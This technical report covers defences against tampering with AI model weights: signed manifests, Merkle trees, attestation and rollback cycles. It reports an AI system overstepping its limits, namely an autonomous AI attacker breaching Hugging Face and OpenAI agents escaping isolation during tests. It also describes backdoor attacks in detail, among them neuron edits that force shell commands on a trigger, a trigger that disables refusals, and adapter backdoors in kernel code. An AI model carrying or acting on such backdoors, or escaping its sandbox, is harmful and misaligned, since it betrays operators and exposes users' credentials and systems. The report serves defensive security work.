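# Automatic rollback and self-healing defences for tampered AI model weights

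## What are tampered weights, and what would it take to undo the tampering?

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them. The software that runs the model combines its input with these numbers, layer after layer, so someone who can alter the weights can change what the model does without changing any code. In this report, tampering means any change to the weights that their developer or operator did not authorise.

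Developers save weights as checkpoints, each a copy of the full set at one point in time. According to Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), a model file contains the weights, a description of the architecture in some formats, and optional notes and labels. An engineer who compares two versions of a program can see which lines changed and often guess why, but comparing two checkpoints produces a list of changed numbers with little indication of their effect. Most defences therefore check whether the weights are the same set that the operator approved, which is a narrower question than whether they are good. If the weights differ, the remedy is to restore the approved set.

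Rollback means replacing the running model with an earlier verified version. A verified version is a checkpoint that the operator approved for use and whose identity has been confirmed against a trusted record. This check confirms only identity, so a verified version will still contain any backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) that was in the checkpoint when the operator approved it.

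Security engineers divide their work into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply this division to AI. Stealing the weights breaches confidentiality, tampering with them breaches integrity, and an outage is a failure of availability. Each needs different defences, since limits on copying weights out of a data centre do little against someone who overwrites them in place, and rollback does nothing about a stolen copy. Protecting integrity can also reduce availability. An operator who stops the model at every failed check keeps altered weights out of service but causes outages, and an attacker who can trigger false alarms can easily cause those outages too. Banerjee and Aarne think that market pressure protects availability, since outages lose revenue, and that confidentiality has begun to receive attention, but that integrity has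 received too little.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data a greater danger than direct changes to weights, because crude edits are easy to spot: zeroed weights are visible on inspection, and random noise pushes the model's error well above the figure that developers logged with the checkpoint. That seems right for crude edits, but a model swap could be harder to detect. In a swap, the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one, and a competently trained substitute may show neither sign. Banerjee and Aarne single out the swap as a concern and consider signed checksums of the weights the most promising defence. Checksums don't protect against poisoned data, because the developer unwittingly authorises the resulting weights, which then match the approved checkpoint.

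### Hashes, signatures and what they rest on

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. For example, the letters H and h differ by one bit in common text encodings. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the other 56 characters are just as different.

A file hash reliably detects changes to a checkpoint, but it doesn't measure how harmful they are. Flipping any single bit completely changes the hash, even if the checkpoint is several hundred gigabytes. Suppose one weight is 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Flipping its lowest bit changes it to about 0.504, which would probably make no noticeable difference. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could wreck the output.

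A hash is useful only if the attacker cannot replace the reference value along with the file. A signature addresses this by proving cryptographically that the holder of a given key vouched for a given hash. Anyone can compute a new checksum for an altered file, but only the keyholder can sign it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) also describes plain file checksums as insufficient, but on the grounds that an attacker may alter weights subtly while the model appears to work as before. Key control is the better reason, since a subtle change alters the hash as surely as a large one.

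A valid signature on a file does not show whether a remote server actually loaded that file. Attestation addresses this with a signed report from the hardware stating what software or data it has loaded. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a research design for AI agents that work across organisations, compares the running model, one of its tools and its standing instructions with approved versions before the agent acts. In the designers' tests, attempts to secretly substitute another model always succeeded without this check and never succeeded with it. The tests used a fixed list of attacks, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who targets the attestation itself.

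Such an attacker is a serious concern because some component has to compute the hash, hold the key and sign the report. The chain of checks ends at a root of trust, the component whose correctness every other check assumes. Regenscheid (2017) writes in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that designers have to trust this component partly "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) assumes a hardware root of trust, but lists among the possible attacks a modified GPU firmware that reports false measurements, which, if successful, would let tampered weights pass every check.

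### One checkpoint, four places

While a model is training on a cluster, there is no correct hash to compare its weights with because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, each training step changes them. A developer could store the weights, random seeds and data batches of every step, but the volume would be enormous. Exactly repeatable training runs might also let an auditor rerun the training, but they still need research. Developers already save checkpoints and log the error for each, so they could look for sudden jumps in the error. In an essay on the same subject, Banerjee suspects that some developers are moving too fast to bother.

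Hashing becomes useful once training ends, because the weights stop changing. The developer uploads the checkpoint to a registry, a store from which servers fetch models. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an attack at this point. The attacker compromises the registry and plants a model with a dormant backdoor. An application that always fetches the most recent tagged version downloads and runs the planted model when it restarts, even though nobody has touched the application's own server. The proposed defence is to check a signature at download and compare the model's hashes with an authoritative list before the model starts. In practice the signature may cover a manifest, which lists the hashes of all the model's files. ISACA's *When AI Joins the Party Model Integrity Becomes Business Continuity* adds that nobody should edit a registry entry,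 and that any change should become a new version. Models also pass through mirrors and further training by other firms. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* proposes, as an extension of a prototype, that every stop on the way refuse unsigned files and tie each derived model to its verified predecessor.

The file then goes from the store to a server's disk. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* treats storage, the operating system and the hypervisor (the layer that divides one machine into several virtual ones) as possibly hostile. An attacker who controls any of them can alter the weights after they pass the download check, either on the disk or on their way to the chip.

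Weights are finally loaded into the memory of the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs or TPUs) that run the model, and may stay there for weeks while the server answers requests. An attacker with access to that memory can change the copy that the model computes with, while the file on disk keeps its correct hash. A hardware fault can do the same by flipping a bit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically comparing the served model with reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. However, a server often splits a model across several chips or converts its number format on loading, so the bytes in memory no longer match those in the file. The operator then needs a separate reference for the loaded form.

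### The defensive cycle

Suppose that one of these checks fails. The response has five steps: detect, contain, restore, verify, learn.

A check may reveal the tampering, or strange outputs may prompt someone to run one. The time between tampering and its discovery is the detection delay, and everything the model produced in that time is suspect. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented case in which a company takes nine months to discover that its coding model has been inserting security holes. By then, nobody can separate the safe code from the rest. Their case involves poisoned training data, but a swapped checkpoint that went unnoticed for as long would cause much the same problem.

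The operator contains the attack before restoring the weights, because an attacker who still has access can alter the restored copy. This means taking the affected servers out of service and revoking any credentials the attacker may hold. Segmentation limits how far the attacker can get by dividing the network into zones and allowing only listed traffic between them. Zero trust does so by checking every request, wherever it comes from. The operator also needs to keep the altered weights. Regenscheid warns that overwriting the corrupted image during recovery may destroy the evidence of how the attack worked.

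Defenders can restore a tampered model by rollback or by in-place repair, which rewrites only the altered weights and leaves the rest of the model loaded. In-place repair requires a check precise enough to locate the altered weights. Both methods need correct values to restore from, stored where the attacker could not reach them.

The operator then verifies the resulting weights before traffic returns, preferably in the memory of the machine that will serve them. Operators may be tempted to skip this step under pressure. In its guidance on recalling a model, the security vendor Zentera warns that a second bad file is likely to get through during a rushed recall. It advises testing the model on a small part of the service first, known as a canary, and returning to the suspended state if the test fails. It also advises keeping the withdrawn model's hash on record, so that staff can confirm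 that no machine still runs that model and notice if it reappears.

Learning means finding and fixing the vulnerability the attacker used, and adding what the attacker left behind to future checks. Regenscheid calls the alternative an "attack/recovery cycle", in which the operator restores the same version that the attacker has already compromised. With model weights, the vulnerability is more likely to be in the model store's permissions or the server's software than in the checkpoint, so restoring the checkpoint doesn't fix it.

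People disagree about how much of this to automate because their priorities differ. Regenscheid notes that full automation allows faster recovery when an attack hits many machines at once, while manual recovery gives an administrator time to collect evidence and decide what to do. Zentera's compromise is to have approval in advance for cutting off affected sessions, but to let a named administrator decide whether to block a model across the whole fleet.

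### Where the cycle comes from

Computer scientists were designing self-repairing systems long before large AI models existed. Huebscher and McCann's survey of the field traces the term "autonomic computing" to IBM in 2001, where it described systems that manage themselves much as the nervous system manages breathing. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a manager program for each component that repeatedly monitors the component, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it. Monitoring and analysis correspond to detection in the cycle above, while planning and execution correspond to containment and restoration.

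Their worked example is a rollback. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately goes back to its old version. Only then does a diagnostic program search the logs, work out which module caused the trouble and send a report to a developer.

The accounting example has no adversary, and nobody in it asks whether the old version has been changed. Kephart and Chess defined self-healing as the detection, diagnosis and repair of localised faults that arise from bugs or hardware failures, and discussed large-scale malicious attacks separately, under self-protection. Tampered weights don't fit neatly into either category. The repair looks like self-healing, but whoever caused the damage may also have tampered with the logs, the tests and the old version.

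In May 2018, NIST published its final guidelines on protecting firmware, the low-level software stored in a device's own chips, as Special Publication 800-193. They call for protection against unauthorised changes, detection of any that occur, and secure recovery. Regenscheid's 2017 draft sets out conditions for trustworthy recovery. Corrupting the running firmware must not defeat the detector, compromise the information it relies on, or make the firmware unrecoverable. The recovery image should be protected independently of the running copy, and the device must verify the image's authenticity before restoring it.

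The draft also treats rollback as a danger. An attacker who forces a device back to an authentic older version with a known weakness can exploit that weakness without forging anything, so devices should refuse unauthorised rollbacks.

All of this carries over to weights fairly directly. A backup checkpoint gives little protection if the same compromised account can overwrite it, and the command that triggers a rollback needs guarding as closely as the one that uploads a new model. But the guidelines apply to weights only by analogy, because they cover a GPU's firmware and not the model in its memory, which is far larger than any firmware image. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains that they also cover the firmware of the baseboard management controller, the small computer through which staff administer a server remotely. Programs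 that hash weights run on top of such components, so their results are unreliable if the server's firmware is corrupted.

### What "self-healing" means

The term "self-healing" has since spread to methods that have little in common. In work on memory faults, it usually means repair, which involves finding the altered weights and restoring their correct values. Elsewhere it means reloading a saved copy. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), which covers models running on distributed devices near the source of their data, counts rollback to a checkpoint as self-healing, along with moving tasks to healthy machines and resetting or retraining faulty components. Repair and reloading can both undo tampering. Moving tasks only contains the problem, and retraining produces new weights that nobody has yet approved, so neither restores a known model.

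*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) uses "self-healing" to describe a controller that adjusts a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input, to pull them back towards the pattern of clean data. The method does not change the weights, so it might reduce the effects of tampering on some inputs but cannot undo it.

The parts of the complete cycle come from separate literatures. Supply-chain engineers work on signed files, hardware researchers on bit flips, machine-learning researchers on backdoors, and network engineers on segmentation. Some designs combine a few of these parts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* combines signature and hash checks with monitoring for unauthorised memory access, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* links attestation to a refusal to run a substituted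 model. Zentera's recall procedure perhaps comes closest to the complete cycle, but it is vendor advice, not a report on a running system. No public account of a deployed system that combines all the parts has surfaced, though this is only weak evidence that none exists, since operators have good reason to keep such details private.

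## How can an attacker change a model's weights, and has it happened?

Attacks on weights differ mainly in what the attacker has to reach, and this largely determines what evidence remains afterwards.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a whole checkpoint | The operator's model store, or an operator willing to download a stranger's version | A different hash, if the operator has the right one to compare |
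| Editing a few weights in a file | The stored checkpoint | A different hash, and a small set of changed numbers beside the original |
| Altering weights in memory | The running server | None in the file, but the loaded bytes differ from their reference |
| Corrupting training | Text that the developer will collect, or the training system | None in any comparison with the official checkpoint, which is itself bad |

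An attacker who wants to replace a checkpoint in a private store needs a stolen account or a compromised server. Open-weight models are an easier route because anyone can download one, alter it and publish the result on a public hub such as Hugging Face. Many people want altered versions that are smaller or better at a particular task. If an operator downloads the attacker's version, its hash will match the hub's record because the hub recorded the hash of the attacker's file. Comparing the file with the original developer's checkpoint will show changes, but an honest altered version would also differ from the original.

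Editing a few weights takes the same access but leaves nearly all of the file unchanged. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues consider two attackers, a stranger who publishes an altered copy and an employee who can write to the weights before the company deploys them. Microsoft, where they work, also warns of compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A hash shows that the file has changed but not where. An engineer who has the original can find the exact edit by comparing the two files weight by weight.

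The operator has to check every file the server loads for the model. Developers often distribute a modified model as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server loads on top of the original. A malicious adapter doesn't change the original's hash, so checking that hash alone won't detect it.

An attacker needs access to the running server to alter weights in memory. Rowhammer attacks, for example, flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. An attacker might also alter weights through a compromised DPU, a separate computer on the server's network card. Reloading the model from the stored file erases both the change and the evidence of it.

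Some of a model's weights may be stored outside the accelerator. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that look up part of what they have learned in very large tables, which a server can keep in its ordinary memory. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the table holds about 51 billion weights. A check that covers only accelerator memory would miss changes to a table stored this way. The paper's attack altered the stored checkpoint, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to change the table in memory.

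Someone who poisons the training data needs no access to the weights, because the developer's own training run makes the change.

### Small edits to a stored model

Lazarus, by Zeng and colleagues, makes the smallest edit of the 2026 demonstrations. It targets agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. The attack repurposes a few dormant neurons in the model's last layer. Neurons are small units with their own weights, and dormant ones hardly affect ordinary output. When a trigger appears in the text the agent is reading, each repurposed neuron forces the next token (a word or part of a word) of a command the attacker has chosen. A short command is enough, because it can download and run a much longer program. The damage then depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

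In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for command-line work, the group edited seven of the layer's roughly 12,000 neurons. They tested the result on recordings of agents at work, with a harmless command as the payload. When the trigger was present, the edited model predicted the full command at least 98.8% of the time, even when the group fitted the edit on only 23 examples. It never predicted the command in the about 2,100 trigger-free recordings tested for each kind of trigger, but with a sample of that size the true rate of accidental activation could still be as high as 1 in 700.

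Press reports usually give ten neurons instead of seven. The figure of ten comes from a separate demonstration on the same model, described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Each neuron supplies about one token, so the number depends on the length of the command. Papailiopoulos set the edited agent to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns, then a "connection refused" error triggered it to issue a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

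The 98.8% figure comes from the main tests, in which Zeng and colleagues supplied the recorded text and the correct earlier tokens of the command, then checked what the model would predict next. That single run is useful evidence because agents weren't acting freely in those tests. The researchers acknowledge that trials with freely acting models would help show whether the findings extend to complete attacks.

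The attack was also less reliable in other tests. Editing six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B made it produce the command 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. Agent programs require commands in different formats, and when the group tried to make one edit work across several programs, success ranged from 26% to 75%. It was 40% for a program whose format they had left out of the fitting. An attacker who doesn't know what software the victim runs would probably get success rates closer to these.

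Each neuron has three lists of weights, each as long as the model's internal width. If that width is 4,096, which is common for models of this size, editing seven neurons changes about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model.

Ordinary testing probably wouldn't reveal such an edit. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 and two edited versions completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be luck, and an operator who saw only the lower score would have no reason to suspect anything. Microsoft and NVIDIA write more generally in joint guidance that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," as quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

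Fogel and colleagues got a comparable result with BadEngram on a much larger model. They changed 32.8 million of the 176 billion weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 0.019%, all in the parts that feed table entries into the rest of the model. Their backdoor stops the model refusing harmful requests when a meaningless string appears in the prompt. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the edited model complied with 47.8% with the trigger and 0.9% without it. A second edited version, trained for another set, AdvBench, complied with 64.0% with the trigger and 0% without it. The unedited model complied with at most 3.5% of either set. The tests were small, at 115 and 50 requests, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance. The AdvBench version also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original.

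The same group studied the mechanism in a model of 14.2 million parameters, where the backdoor worked 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the altered table entries with clean ones, the success rate fell to 0.15%. In-place repair may therefore need to correct only a small part of the weights, but the defender has to know which part. In another version, they changed only the weights around the table, and the backdoor still worked 90.3% of the time. Restoring the table would have had no effect in that case because its entries had not been altered.

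### Retrained substitutes

An attacker can use further training to produce a complete substitute for a model. The security company ProjectDiscovery did this in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026). An abliterated model is one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Such models are popular, and the company considers them the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them. Its researchers planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model and ran it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their video shows the model sending out a project's credentials as soon as the trigger phrase appears, but it doesn't show how reliably the attack works. Help Net Security identifies the model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reports that the work required a public dataset and a rented GPU.

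In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, used adapters to give five open-weight models the same backdoor. When a backdoored model repairs code from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, it also inserts an unwanted line, which was harmless in the experiment. All five models inserted the line in every one of 613 kernel tests and in none of 328 others, and they made the correct repair each time. Because the trigger is a kind of code and not a particular phrase, a search for suspicious strings would find nothing. The same result in five models from four companies is hard to dismiss, though the perfect score is a little less impressive because 463 of the kernel tests drew on only four files and AISLE sells a product that addresses the problem.

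None of this was expensive. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30, and the smallest of the five models took 14 minutes to alter. The expertise may also be getting easier to obtain. According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code discovered the central idea of Lazarus autonomously in February 2026. However, TechRadar reports that Papailiopoulos had asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it, which was a strong hint.

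### Is poisoned training data still the greater threat?

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights below poisoned data because zeroed weights and added noise are easy to spot. Both are what they call "sabotage", which makes a model worse, whereas "subversion" makes the model serve the attacker. A subverter has good reason to preserve the model's general performance, so we can infer little from these two examples about the edits a subverter would choose.

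Lazarus allows a more direct test. It doesn't depend on zeroed weights, so that sign is missing. The other sign is a sharp rise in the model's error, and Zeng and colleagues measured something very close to this, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and the edited model's:

KL = Σ P(t) · log [P(t) / Q(t)]

Here P(t) is the probability that the original model gives to t as the next token, Q(t) is the edited model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. On text that the original model wrote, it is roughly how much the edit raises the average error per token. For Nemotron-Terminal-8B, it was 0.0022 on trigger-free text when the group used their full set of examples. For comparison, a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have an error of 0.69 per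 token.

That is far from a sharp rise. A developer who reran the same test text might still notice a change of this size, but one that careful could simply compare hashes. Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning does apply to careless work. The first version of the same edit gave a KL divergence of 2.8, more than a thousand times that of the refined version.

The refined edit still leaves a trace in the weights, because the repurposed neurons have unusual values. Zeng and colleagues tested whether a defender could find this trace without the original, using 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints but gave no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean checkpoints but also wrongly cleared 41% of the edited ones. A purpose-built statistical detector did best, catching 32 of 35 edited checkpoints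 in the final test and wrongly flagging 3 of 31 clean ones.

At that error rate, if one upload in a thousand to a public hub carried such an edit, the detector would flag about a hundred untampered models for every tampered one it caught. The edited checkpoints were also all variants of one attack on three base models. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, complains in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates. The paper does give them, but he is right that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch edits designed to evade it.

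Tampering is easy to detect with a trusted copy of the original. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's files with a manifest signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean Qwen checkpoint and rejected the altered one. Papailiopoulos also told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified weights. In practice, a small targeted edit therefore belongs in the same category as a model swap, which Banerjee and Aarne already treat as an exception to their ranking. Their preferred defence, signed checksums, works against both.

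A better argument for ranking poisoned data first is that an outsider can plant text on public websites without breaking in anywhere, whereas editing a closed model requires write access to it. But Banerjee and Aarne concede that an outside poisoner cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. An attacker who edits weights can choose the behaviour and test it before planting it. Their ranking seems right for a developer who guards its own weights well, but it's probably wrong for an operator who downloads modified models from public hubs, where the attacker doesn't need to break in.

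Banerjee and Aarne also leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats because they argue that altering a model pays badly compared with theft. But a backdoored agent that hands over credentials is a tool for theft, so that judgement may need revisiting too.

### What has happened outside the laboratory?

In all of these demonstrations the researchers altered their own copies of a model, and none had a victim. In an older one, PoisonGPT, the researchers also uploaded the altered model for others to download. The company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state a particular falsehood, and in 2023 put it on Hugging Face, where it looked like the original. Mada says this happened "in the wild", while Zeng and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The second description seems fairer, because although the public could download the model, Mithril altered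 it to publicise the danger.

Attackers have planted harmful model files on public hubs, but the known cases involve code hidden in the files rather than changes to the weights. Synacktiv, a security company, describes models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of a computer as soon as someone loaded them. The code was in a pickle file, a format that can run programs when it is loaded. Microsoft treats hidden code and behaviour trained into the weights as separate threats, and recommends malware scanning as the first defence against the code. Restoring the weights does not undo what a hidden program has already done on the server.

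The most relevant breach took place at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in its data-processing software and ran code on one of its machines. The attacker took control of that machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker was an autonomous AI system, and the company's log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events. When the disclosure was published, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. According to Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI later reported that its own agents had bypassed their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

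Hugging Face found that the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger statement about its container images and published packages, which it said it had verified as clean. Hugging Face did not specify whether "no evidence" meant that investigators had compared every public model with a trusted record, or only that they had found no sign of a change in the logs. It also did not say whether any of the stolen credentials would have allowed someone to overwrite a model. The breach shows that an attacker can penetrate deep into a major model store. It might have led to tampering, but it gives no reason to believe that the hosted models changed.

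Banerjee and Aarne claim that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text later let users bypass R1's safety rules. They rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is accurate, an outsider changed the behaviour of a major released model without breaking into the company. But the change came through the training data, so the official checkpoint contained it from the start, and DeepSeek had no earlier clean copy of R1 to restore.

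When one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times to investigate (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Even a proven backdoor would not by itself establish tampering, because the developer might have put it there.

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker altering the weights of a model in service. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus. This is reassuring only to the extent that operators would notice such a change. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests, so an operator who never compares the weights with a trusted reference could miss the change and never report it.

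## How are stored weights checked before they are loaded?

To check a stored checkpoint, an operator needs a record of the approved weights and a program that repeats the same calculation just before the server loads them. The publisher, usually the developer, makes the record in five steps:

1. Gather the files that make up the checkpoint, and split large ones into blocks if finer checks would be useful.
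2. Hash each file or block.
3. List the names and hashes in a manifest.
4. Sign the manifest.
5. Enter the signature in an append-only log, where anyone can add an entry but nobody can change or remove an old one without detection.

Before loading the model, the operator's program checks the signature and the log entry, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with those in the manifest. If any hash differs, the program does not load the model.

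The files have to be hashed before any other software opens them. Hashing only reads the bytes, so it can't run code hidden in a pickle file. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, cite an estimate that about 55% of the models on Hugging Face use pickle-based formats. When they wrote, the hub scanned uploads for malicious pickles and known viruses but not for attacks on the weights, and it marked suspicious files as unsafe without blocking the download.

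Stored weights need to be checked even if they were downloaded over an encrypted connection. TLS, the encryption used for secure web pages, protects a model only in transit, not once it is on the server's disk, as Sharif points out in an individual proposal (not a standard) to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

### Finding the altered block

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can show which part of a file has changed. Suppose the publisher splits a checkpoint into four blocks, B1 to B4. H is the hash function and | means joining two values end to end:

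h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), h3 = H(B3), h4 = H(B4)

h12 = H(h1 | h2), h34 = H(h3 | h4)

root = H(h12 | h34)

The publisher signs only the root. An attacker then changes one weight in B3. The operator hashes all four blocks, because any of them might have changed, and gets a different root. One level down, h12 matches the publisher's value, so B1 and B2 are unchanged, but h34 doesn't match. Below h34, h4 matches and h3 doesn't, so the altered block is B3. The operator finds it by comparing short hashes, without hashing any block a second time. After replacing B3 with a good copy, the operator recomputes only h3, h34 and the root.

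The publisher's intermediate values can come from an untrusted server. If someone had falsified them, they wouldn't combine to give the signed root.

A plain list of hashes would work just as well for four blocks, but the tree is more useful for large models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses blocks of 8,192 bytes, which would divide a 1-terabyte checkpoint into about 122 million blocks. A list of 32-byte hashes for all of them would take up 3.9 GB. With a tree, an operator who holds only the 32-byte root can check any single block using 27 other hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

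### What the signature covers and who holds the key

The main open format for signing and checking model files is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that one signature covers a manifest of all the files in a model's bundle. These can include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that each manifest entry pairs a file's hash with its path. The check would therefore also fail if someone swapped the names of two genuine files.

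The manifest lists whole files, so a failed check identifies the file but not the altered block. That is enough for an operator to download the file again, but not to repair it in place. An adapter from another publisher needs its own signature.

OMS lets the publisher choose how to manage keys. A company can use its existing certificate system, a self-signed certificate or a simple pair of keys, but then someone has to guard a private key for as long as people rely on it. The alternative is Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The signer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. It then records the signature in a public log. There is no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the signer's login can still sign as them. That signature will appear in the log, but this helps only if the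 publisher watches for entries it didn't make.

A valid signature gives little protection unless the operator knows who should have signed the model. Anyone can open an account and sign a file, so an attacker could sign a swapped model in their own name, and it would pass a check that only tested whether the signature was valid. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the operator to state the expected identity and the provider that vouches for it.

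A signature also does not prevent the kind of forced rollback that Regenscheid describes for firmware, because every release the publisher ever signed may still pass. The operator therefore needs its own protected list of approved manifests, and the loading program should accept only manifests on that list.

The operator will often have to sign models as well. Converting a model to a smaller number format or a safer file type changes its bytes, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The operator should verify the original, convert it in a protected environment and sign the result. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a design from Intel Labs, lists this repeated signing as one of the main burdens of the approach, because one base model can have thousands of variants.

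Signing tools exist, but an operator can't yet assume that a model will arrive with a signature. NVIDIA says that it signs each model version with OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues thank contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat, among others, but helping to write a standard doesn't mean that a company signs its own releases. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025, and *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), released that October, was still labelled "Alpha". *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) sets out maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing, with separate material for model producers and users.

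### Models without a signature

In their joint guidance of October 2026, quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to "establish provenance before behavior". The operator should first use a signature to confirm that the file matches the one the developer published, and only then test how the model behaves. If there is no signature, the operator should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

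That order makes sense because comparing hashes takes minutes and gives a definite answer, whereas ordinary testing would probably miss an edit like Lazarus. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks. Recording a risk doesn't reduce it, though, and someone still has to decide whether an unsigned model may handle credentials or run commands.

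Cisco's Model Provenance Kit may help with unsigned models. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), it compares models to establish whether they are related. Its first stage compares their configurations and structure before loading any weights. This could help staff investigating an incident work out whether a fault began in the model, its parent or later training.

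A tool that identifies a model's ancestry cannot replace a signature. A backdoored copy of a Qwen model is still derived from Qwen, so a tool that correctly identified its ancestry would give no warning.

### What hashing costs

Hashing a 1-terabyte checkpoint in a single stream at 2 GB per second would take 500 seconds, or a little over 8 minutes. Eight streams working on separate files would take about a minute if the disks could supply 16 GB per second. The server has to read the files to load them anyway, so some of this time may overlap with loading.

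The rate of 2 GB per second is an assumption, and published figures vary. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* estimates that an ordinary processor would take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. But it gives "several minutes" for a single 100 GB model, which implies a slower rate. Gan and Ghodsi measured up to 26 seconds for an 8.6 GB model, depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed they measured, about 0.33 GB per second, the terabyte would take 50 minutes. Eight minutes therefore seems reasonable for SHA-256, which many modern processors have instructions to accelerate, but optimistic for some other hash functions.

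Even a 50-minute check would fit within a recovery that takes hours. The time matters more to an operator who wants to check every model on every server at every restart. When checks are slow, operators are also tempted to save the result and skip the next check, but a saved result is worthless if someone has altered the file since.

Accelerators can make the check much faster. In Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, each GPU thread hashes one block, and further threads combine the hashes in pairs until they reach the root. PyTorch, a common framework for running models, complicates this by scattering a model's layers across GPU memory. Copying the layers into one continuous stretch solves the problem but doubles the memory needed. Hashing each layer separately avoids the copy and gives a hash per layer, but it is slow for models with many layers. The fastest method in most tests leaves the layers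 in place and gives each thread the address of its block. For the 8.6 GB model, this used only 54 MB of extra memory.

| Hash function | GPU | Model | Speed compared with a processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | RTX A6000 | GPT2, 124 million weights | 11 times |
| SHA-256 | A100 | GPT2-XL, 1.6 billion weights | 52 times |
| SHA3 | RTX A6000 | GPT2-XL, 1.6 billion weights | 269 times |

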